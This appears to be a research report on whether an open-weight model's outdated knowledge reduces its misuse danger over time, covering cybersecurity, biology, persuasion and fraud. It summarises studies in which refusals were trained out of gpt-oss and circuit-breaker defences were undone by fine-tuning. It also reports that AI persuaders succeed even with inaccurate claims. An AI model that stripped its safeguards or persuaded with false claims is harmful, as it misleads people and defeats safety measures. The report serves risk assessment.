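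Attackers have so far been no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI than other flaws. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search for flaws, had reported 23,019 findings, but VulnCheck could connect only 126 to published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of them.

VulnCheck's conclusion that the danger has been exaggerated may be premature. Some of the unpublished findings may be duplicates or harmless, but others may be real flaws that still have no patch. Attackers can't look these up, which could be one reason so few have been used.

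The number of people who check and repair software has not kept pace with the number of vulnerability reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes AI-generated reports arriving faster than staff can assess them. It says the backlog forced some programmes that pay for reports to close, including curl's.

Organisations were already falling behind before most of this surge. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of cases in Qualys's data rose by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Organisations closed 68% more cases, but a larger share stayed open at every point in the table. Part of the growth came from wider scanning, so the danger didn't necessarily rise by 78%. In all four years, organisations closed only about 40% of cases in the first week after detection. According to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), Verizon suggested that this rate might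 be a "speed of light", or upper limit, for any process that relies on human approval.

Verizon's and Qualys's figures end in 2025, so we can't tell from them whether AI has since sped up repairs. Deadlines have become tighter, and VulnCheck reports that a new CISA directive recommends patching the riskiest flaws in as little as three days. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from months to hours. Google Cloud expects AI to help defenders too, by finding and repairing flaws before attackers use them.

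Most of the flaws that remained open after a year already had patches, so writing patches faster would do little to close them. According to Qualys, installation is slow because organisations have to test patches, wait for approved maintenance times and work out who is responsible for a machine. AI could still shorten the wait for a patch, since models can already write working repairs for many flaws.

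## Which harmful uses depend least on recent knowledge?

A list of security flaws becomes less useful as people fix the affected machines, but much of the knowledge behind other harmful uses doesn't go out of date. A known compound will be as toxic in 2029 as it was in 2026, and people were using the same methods to win strangers' trust before computers existed.

The table ranks four common concerns from least to most dependent on recent facts. The order is a judgement based on the kinds of facts each use needs.

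| Use | What stays valid | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Established biology and chemistry | Properties of known organisms and compounds, published methods | New findings, suppliers, regulations |
| Persuasion | Arguing, explaining, adapting to a listener | Current events, officeholders, statistics |
| Fraud and impersonation | Writing convincingly, keeping up a false identity | Names, procedures, the target's circumstances |
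| Intrusion into computers | Reading code, recognising common mistakes | Which flaws are public, which machines still have them |

Of these uses, intrusion depends most on recent knowledge because part of it relies on lists of known flaws. However, agents did almost as well on flaws disclosed after their knowledge cutoffs as on older ones.

### Models that never learned a subject

The closest experiment on missing knowledge removed a subject from the training data instead of a time period. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. All the models had the same design, 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training, so differences in their scores should come from the choice of text. To avoid working with dangerous material, the researchers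 tested the models on a stand-in, WMDP-Bio, which is a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology.

Their filter first searched each document for terms typical of scientific papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. The strong filter deleted the rest. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could readmit harmless ones. Even the version that needed the most computation increased the total by less than 1%.

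WMDP-Bio can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a completion test of 1,076 questions and calculated the probability of each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. Guessing would score about 25% on either test. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge and language.

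| Training text | Multiple choice | Completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |

On the completion test, the filters removed almost all of the ordinary model's above-chance score. On the multiple-choice test they removed about half, cutting the score from 18 points above chance to 9 or 10. Some of the remaining score may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, which a biology filter wouldn't remove. The filters hardly changed the models' general ability.

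Further training restored the missing knowledge only slowly. After 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject, the filtered models still had lower biology scores than the unfiltered model. Training them on unrelated Wikipedia text had no effect on their scores.

Giving them the information to read worked much better. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of such papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost matched the unfiltered model when the right abstract was in their context. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which led the work, compares this to retrieval that always finds the right page and nothing misleading. It suggests that the small remaining gap may arise because a model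 does best when it can combine the passage with its own knowledge.

One defence, circuit breaking, did prevent models from using the abstracts. It is an additional stage of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, so the model fails even when given the answer. But fine-tuning can undo this, and none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can try.

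### Missing by subject and missing by date

A knowledge cutoff works like a filter that removes documents by date. A model from early 2026 lacks papers published in 2028 much as the filtered models lack papers on biological threats, but both can still read the missing papers if given them.

The filter removed a field's basic concepts along with its latest results, whereas a cutoff leaves decades of earlier work in place. In an established field, the last three years of work are a small part of the whole, and the earlier work helps a model understand them. If models with almost no background could nearly match an ordinary model once they had the abstract, a model that lacks only the newest papers should be able to use those papers at least as well when given them.

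An outdated model may have learned a result that later work corrected, and models sometimes keep an old answer despite reading a newer one. The filtered models lacked this disadvantage because they had little old knowledge that could conflict with the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues also added deliberately falsified versions of the papers to the training text. They expected this to lower scores on the biology test further, but it often raised them. They suspect that the false text still made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. Partly wrong knowledge may therefore be more useful to a model than no knowledge, at least on a multiple-choice test.

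The open-book result is also limited because each question needed only one abstract, which the researchers supplied. A real project would need many documents, and an AI agent could make a mistake with each of them. But the models tested were small and weak even for their size, and stronger models make better use of what they read.

### What search added to gpt-oss

OpenAI tested the combination of fine-tuning and search before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as a skilled adversary could with a computing budget of millions of dollars. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then trained one version further on biology and another on cybersecurity. Both versions could browse the web.

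The biology version improved substantially on many tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to browsing and the removal of refusals, but the two effects are hard to separate. The released model had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, which means that much of the improvement there came from removing refusals. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the final version beat o3, an OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest.

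It was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. For one of these tests, experts wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that could not be found online. Browsing can update a model only with published information, and some laboratory knowledge is never published.

In cybersecurity, browsing added almost nothing. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. But the tasks were puzzles from security competitions, and the researchers had blocked the websites that published solutions. A real attacker exploiting a known vulnerability can read the public notice, which is the equivalent of a published solution. The 4% figure is therefore a better guide to self-contained puzzles than to attacks on outdated machines, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that a short description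 of a flaw helps an agent a great deal. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which newer knowledge wouldn't have fixed.

The study also provides some evidence about models that lack only part of a subject. OpenAI had cut several biology collections by about half in the training data for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. Once the researchers had removed the refusals from both, the two did about equally well on biology tests. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the models differ in other ways. Halving a collection also removes papers of every date instead of only the newest. But the comparison suggests that losing part of a subject, as happens with a cutoff, weakens a model far less than losing all of it.

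Both gpt-oss and o3 are weak by current standards, so their absolute scores say little about the danger of newer open-weight models.

### When published information isn't enough

One objection to worrying about search, raised by O'Brien and colleagues, is that a person can use the same search tool to find any hazardous information a model can find, so the model may add little. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model adds in a real laboratory.

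The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had eight weeks to work on five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without language models, while the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. All of them knew what they had to achieve but had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

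The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the group with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76).

This doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results favoured the group with models:

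- **Single tasks.** In growing cells, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The group with models also had higher success rates in three of the other four tasks.
- **Partial progress.** A larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- **All tasks combined.** A statistical model that Hong and colleagues added after the trial estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a small harm and a large benefit.

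Both groups could read whatever was on the public web that day, yet 94% of participants didn't complete the core tasks. A lack of recent published information can't explain most of these failures. A lack of practical skill probably explains some of them, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching somebody handle cells seems to teach things that a written answer doesn't.

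But a lack of information may still have limited participants, who had to identify the right materials for their particular problem. The models often got this wrong in the DNA assembly task. The group with models ordered its first materials sooner but was no more likely to order the correct ones. A better model could help participants choose correctly, even without more recent training data. The trial also had no group without internet access, so it can't show how much public information contributed.

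The trial gives a rough upper limit on how much a model's usefulness falls as it ages. Both groups had the web, so the difference between them measures how much having a model helped. Replacing a current model with one that is three years out of date should reduce success no more than taking the model away, unless its outdated answers mislead people. By the central estimate, taking it away would divide the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. This limit applies to novices using mid-2025 models. A stronger model may help more, so its age could matter more.

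### Why persuasion ages slowly

Persuasion doesn't require a laboratory, and models are already very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 text conversations held between October 2025 and May 2026. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to change a participant's opinion on a British policy question. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

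Most of the AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information they give. They wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made only about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could also barely tell when a partner gave them false information. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had made things up was 0.05.

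An outdated statistic is a kind of inaccurate claim, so a model that relies on old figures probably loses little persuasive power. Even if a third of its 37 claims became unusable, it would still have about 25, twice as many as the slowed-down AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test outdated claims separately, and few people would notice a three-year-old unemployment rate, while many would notice the wrong prime minister.

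Models can also persuade people about events that happened after their training. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* examined conversations held soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American activist, in September 2025.

The 2026 paper reports that short conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about both events. The training data can't have covered the events, so the model had to rely on general arguments or on information in its context. In the days after the attempt on Trump, almost nothing was publicly known about the attacker or his motives, so even a perfect search would have found little.

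Some persuasive text contains nothing that could go out of date. In one condition of *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told an AI to argue against conspiracy theories without using evidence or reasoned argument. It appealed to emotions such as the desire for justice and fear of unchecked power. Among the published examples, one person's belief in a theory about the Kennedy assassination fell from 80 to 70, while another's belief about Jeffrey Epstein's death stayed at 100. These are selected cases, so they don't show how well the approach works on average.

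Current information matters more for a long campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of 10 months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Anyone who wanted a lasting effect would probably have to repeat the conversations as the news and arguments changed. A frozen model would need search to keep up, but it could use the same skill each time.

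### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud relies on the same skill but leaves less room for factual errors. Knowing how to write in the right tone, keep up a false identity and respond to doubts stays useful over time, but staff names, an organisation's procedures and the target's circumstances change.

Much of this second part was never in any model's weights. Training data seldom covers a private person's recent circumstances, so a fraudster has to supply them in the context however late the model's cutoff is. Public details change slowly enough that many of those in the training data will still be correct. At the rate estimated earlier for heads of organisations, about 0.07 changes per year, 81% of the names would still be right after three years, and a search could correct most of the others.

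The remaining errors could matter more than in a political argument, because people usually know who their manager is but may not know whether a statistic is current. Such errors would therefore expose a model that relies on memory alone more often as it aged. A model with search would have this problem mainly when it didn't look up the facts.

The best available evidence on whether AI can persuade people to give money comes from a legitimate charity. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

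Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation is therefore less useful to a charity that wants regular donors, but a fraudster may need only one payment. The experiment is weak evidence about larger sums or people who have reason to be suspicious, because giving away part of an unexpected pound to a well-known charity is an easy decision.

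Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that scams and influence campaigns have always needed people to run them, and that AI removes much of this need. The saving in labour doesn't depend on recent knowledge, because a frozen model on the same computer can hold as many conversations in 2029 as in 2026.

Hackenburg and colleagues expect online platforms to tighten their identity checks as AI improves, which may make it harder to reach people. Search can give an old model information about a new check, but that isn't enough to pass it. The check would also obstruct a model trained in 2029.

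## Does going out of date make a released model less dangerous over the years?

Going out of date makes a released model somewhat less useful for a few harmful tasks, mainly when it runs without web access. For most of the uses that worry people, the loss is small or easy to make up for. A model may still do less harm in 2029 than in 2026, but the difference would probably be due mostly to other changes, and one change increases the danger.

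### The argument, premise by premise

The case for counting age as a safeguard has three premises:

1. Harmful tasks depend on facts that change.
2. A frozen model's weights don't contain the current versions of those facts.
3. The model can't reliably get them from anywhere else.

If all three premises hold for a task, every copy of the model gets worse at it each year without anyone having to act. That would be welcome, because nobody can take back a model once it has been released. The second premise is true of any frozen model, so the dispute is about the other two.

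The first premise fails for established biology and chemistry, where the properties of known compounds and the published methods stay the same. It mostly fails for persuasion too, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims in a conversation mattered more than their accuracy. The third premise fails for finding unknown vulnerabilities. This requires current information, but nearly all of it is in the program's code, which the user can supply.

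Known vulnerabilities are a closer case. A model frozen before 2028 can't recall a flaw that became public that year, so the first premise holds and the argument depends on the third. But an agent with search can easily find the public notice, which puts it in much the same position as a model that learned about the flaw in training.

The argument is strongest for a model with no web access. By the estimate given earlier, a remembered list of known flaws loses between a third and three quarters of its value over three years. The argument also applies somewhat to small models, which often don't search when they should and sometimes repeat an old fact even when they have retrieved the right page. And it applies to long tasks in fast-changing software, where one changed default that triggers no error message can spoil the result.

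These exceptions probably cover few of the people who could do the most harm. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the risk from the largest open-weight models is likely to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Such actors can usually pay for search access or download an archive, and they have little reason to settle for a small model.

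### Three changes that look like ageing

A model's danger can change for reasons that have nothing to do with what its weights contain. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace the path from a new AI capability to the damage it does. The last three steps are use, initial harm and impact. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, gains access to its files, and sells them to a foreign state. A simple formula, which isn't in their paper, follows the same three steps:

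H = N × p × D

The expected harm from a model in one year (H) depends on the number of harmful attempts people make with it (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (p), and the average damage from a success (D). Staleness lowers p, but three other changes affect these quantities at the same time.

Defences improve. A credible threat of punishment lowers N, staff who recognise deceptive emails lower p, and good backups lower D. N also falls for an old model as people switch to newer ones.

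The third change, the growth of public knowledge, can make a fixed model more dangerous. In his 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt expects the biological risk to rise as researchers design more dangerous viruses and the results become public or easy to work out. A frozen model with search can read those results, which could raise both p and D. The risk could also fall, because he expects better screening of DNA orders to lower it and a sufficiently advanced biodefence to remove it.

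These invented figures show how easily an observer could mistake one cause for another. In 2026, people make 100 attempts with a model, 10% succeed, and each success does one unit of damage, so H is 10. By 2029, staleness has lowered the chance of success by a tenth, and better defences have lowered it by a further 30%, to 6.3%. New public knowledge has raised the damage per success by half. If people still make 100 attempts with the old model, H is 100 × 0.063 × 1.5, or 9.45. If 80 of those attempts use newer models instead, H for the old model is 1.89.

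Most of the fall from 10 to 1.89 comes from people who now make the same attempts with a better model, so ageing has not removed four fifths of the danger.

### Absolute and relative danger

A model's absolute danger is the harm people could do with it in a given year, whatever other tools exist. Its relative danger is how much more harm they could do with it than with the best alternative. The four changes affect these two quantities differently:

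| Change since release | Absolute danger of the old model | Danger relative to newer tools |
|---|---|---|
| Its knowledge goes out of date | Falls | Falls |
| Defences improve | Falls | Depends on whether newer tools can get past them |
| Newer models appear | Stays the same | Falls |
| Public knowledge grows | Can rise | Changes little if newer tools can read it too |

A released model's danger relative to newer models can fall quickly. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Casper said that since January 2025 a powerful new open-weight model had appeared every few weeks and led the rankings until the next one. But if an old model matters less because a stronger one is available, the total danger has probably gone up.

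The fall in relative danger also depends on developers continuing to release stronger models. If they stopped publishing weights in 2027, a model from 2026 might remain the best one available for download for years, and its relative danger would hardly decline. Stopping would still prevent the larger danger from stronger models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that if an open-weight model turns out to be harmful, its developer can stop the downloads and publish a safer version, so that the harmful one becomes obsolete sooner. This should work well for ordinary users, who want a good model and don't mind which, but a person who wants the harmful capability has a reason to keep the old file.

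### Releases that nobody can undo

Casper and colleagues list the fast and irreversible spread of weights among the main reasons open-weight models are hard to manage. They also note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Making this material doesn't require current facts, such as who is in office or which software version is the latest, so a generator's knowledge cutoff offers no protection against it.

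The UK AI Security Institute shares the concern and finds that no existing technique offers hard guarantees. Its researchers consider it especially important to remove harmful material from the training data and to let auditors examine and modify the full model before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models have "no undo button" and propose making a model more open only as its developer demonstrates that this is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that every precaution before release matters more because release is irreversible.

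A good reply is that withholding one model often only delays a capability. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that the cost of reaching a given performance level falls steeply once someone has reached it. A task that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. On this view, the harm due to a release is the extra harm done before others would have had the same capability anyway.

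The delay may still save many lives. Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, though he stresses that this is very uncertain. He starts from a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points or a deadlier pandemic. If his estimate is right, a two-year delay would save about 200,000 lives in expectation.

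Greenblatt nonetheless thinks people most worried about losing control of AI shouldn't campaign against releases at this level. He expects open weights to help outside researchers make later, more powerful systems safer, and believes this benefit probably outweighs the deaths. He doesn't campaign for such releases either. A commenter on the essay replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models, which would weaken the case for releasing them.

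### Adaptation buffers

Toner proposes preparing for a dangerous capability to spread, as an alternative to keeping it secret forever. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first clear forecast of such a capability and its wide availability. Developers can lengthen the buffer by testing for dangerous capabilities earlier or by delaying open releases. In that time, governments and companies could screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, stockpile protective equipment, or help power grid operators improve their security.

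Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has already spread to a given extent. This definition suits frozen models well because it covers what people can change around a model that itself stays fixed. They sort adaptation measures by the step at which each takes effect: avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against the deceptive emails, a company could hide its staff's contact details, train employees to spot fakes, and put misleading documents on its servers.

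Societies rarely adapt without deliberate effort. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of pedestrian deaths in Britain, which fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society can cope with shocks from AI, which could show whether preparations are keeping up.

The main objection is that the buffer may be too short. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety organisation SaferAI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. About 9% of the patching cases Qualys tracked in 2025 were still open after a year, which supports his argument.

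Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short and some defences too hard to build. She also says new techniques might suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. The comparison in these sections excludes such gains by keeping the agent software fixed, but real users can connect an old model to new software, and the improvement could easily outweigh the effect of its outdated knowledge.

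Adaptation is most promising where a few organisations can put a defence in place for everyone. Greenblatt thinks much better screening by companies that make DNA could remove most of the biological risk from models that help amateurs, but not from models that can help with advanced weapons research. Computer security depends on millions of owners installing patches, so a few months' warning helps less. But defenders can use open-weight models too. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026.

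### Added risk and the choice of baseline

Another approach is to judge only how much a model adds to existing risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing this marginal risk. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily new defences could counter the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

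Kapoor and colleagues assessed how much risk open models add in two cases. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because open models made such images much easier to produce and defences were weak. They wrote that "already-released models will continue to be misused", even if future models have robust safeguards. They judged the added risk low for automatic vulnerability detection.

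The second judgement needs revision. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models, and they assumed that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. AI agents have since found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in real organisations' systems, and open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. An analyst who repeated the six steps today might well reach a different result.

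This approach gives a reassuring answer about an old model almost automatically, because a model from 2026 adds little risk once stronger models are available, even if people could do as much harm with it as before. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains the problem with relying on such comparisons. Developers may compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available, and they often don't say which. If each model only has to look acceptable next to the last one, the total risk can become unacceptable without any single release causing alarm.

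If each of ten successive models raises the expected harm by 5% over the one before, the total rises by 63%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this gradual increase to a frog in slowly heating water. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that standards can also collapse suddenly if one company lowers its precautions and many others follow.

Percentages can also mislead because the same percentage rise means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating added risk in absolute terms.

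Defenders of the added-risk approach can answer that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already available. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing tools more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier models, because OpenAI could do little about the model once it was released. Kapoor and colleagues' method also lets analysts choose baselines other than the latest model. Reporting both baselines would show how much one release changes the risk and how much the total risk has changed.

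### Three tasks in 2029

The table estimates how well an open-weight model released in early 2026 would do on three harmless tasks in 2029. The model has the same weights, hardware and agent software as on the day of its release, and it can run programs on the computer. A score of 100 means it succeeds as often as it did on comparable tasks in early 2026. The figures are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not measurements.

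| Task | Without search (judgement) | With search (judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program that uses a changed library | 70–90 | 85–95 |
| Find and repair a flaw in supplied code | 80–95 | 85–100 |
| Explain settled science | 98–100 | 98–100 |

The first task is to draw a chart from a table of temperatures. In 2028, the maintainers of the charting library renamed one parameter and changed how the library treats missing values. The model writes the old parameter name, and the program stops with an error. The agent reads the installed library, finds the new name and runs the program again. The program now draws the chart, but it treats the missing values in a way the user didn't want and gives no error message.

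With search, the agent could find both changes in the library's release notes if it looked for them, and the error message might prompt it to look. A model that could neither search nor run its program would do much worse, perhaps 40 to 60 on the same scale. That range is also a judgement.

In the second task, the owner of a small web server supplies its source code and asks the model to check it for unsafe use of memory. The code was written in 2028, but the model can read it with skills it learned from older code. It finds a place where the program can write past the end of a buffer, adds a length check and runs the tests. It may misjudge code that relies on an unfamiliar library if it can't read the library's source. Search would supply the documentation and show whether somebody had already reported the flaw.

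The lower end of the estimate without search is a rough extrapolation. Gemini 3 Pro stopped about 6% fewer kernel crashes, in relative terms, when the developers' fixes dated from after its cutoff. If age caused the whole difference and the same loss recurred each year, the model would keep a little over 80% of its original ability after three years. The real loss could be smaller or larger, because none of the tests covered a gap much longer than a year.

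In the third task, a student asks how a vaccine prepares the immune system for an infection. Neither the principles nor the model's ability to explain them has changed since 2026. Search could add a recent example, but the student doesn't need one. The judgement allows a point or two for details that later research has corrected.

Only the first task loses much without search, and it is the furthest from the harms that worry people most. Security work relies on much the same abilities as the second task, and advice on known biology or chemistry relies on the same kind of lasting knowledge as the third. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that a good explanation is only part of what a harmful project needs.

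### Testing before release and again later

A developer deciding whether to release a model should give very little weight to the fact that it will go out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that going out of date reduces a model's harm by 5% a year. The total over three years would be 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 2.85 times the first year's harm instead of 3 times. Over ten years, it would be about 8 times instead of 10. A model that is too dangerous to release today would almost certainly still be too dangerous after that reduction.

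Developers should test a model both with and without search, because users will have search. Wallace and colleagues trained their biology version of gpt-oss to browse the web after earlier OpenAI work had shown that browsing substantially improved results on such tests. To estimate added risk fairly, developers also need to give the models they compare against the same tools. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the competing open-weight models the same training and tools, and they acknowledge that this underestimated what those models could do.

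Testers can also estimate early on how a model will handle information newer than its training. A model's knowledge is usually months old by its release, so they could put papers, library changes and security notices from those months in its context and measure how well it uses them.

Someone should then repeat the tests every year with the same weights. Running old and new tasks, each with and without search, would help to separate the causes of any change:

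| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the time of release | Should stay the same, which checks the test itself | Shows the effect of new public knowledge and changes in search |
| New tasks from the current year | Shows the effect of outdated knowledge | Shows what users can do that year |

New tasks may be harder than old ones, so testers would also need a newer model for comparison. They would have to keep the old tasks private, because a solution published online would make the model look more capable than it is.

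Open weights make this kind of repetition easy. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire their closed models, which prevents researchers from repeating earlier work. Anyone who has kept the file of an open-weight model can test exactly the same system years later. Testing couldn't recall the released copies, but defenders could use the results to see where an old model had become more dangerous, and developers could use them to make better forecasts before the next release.
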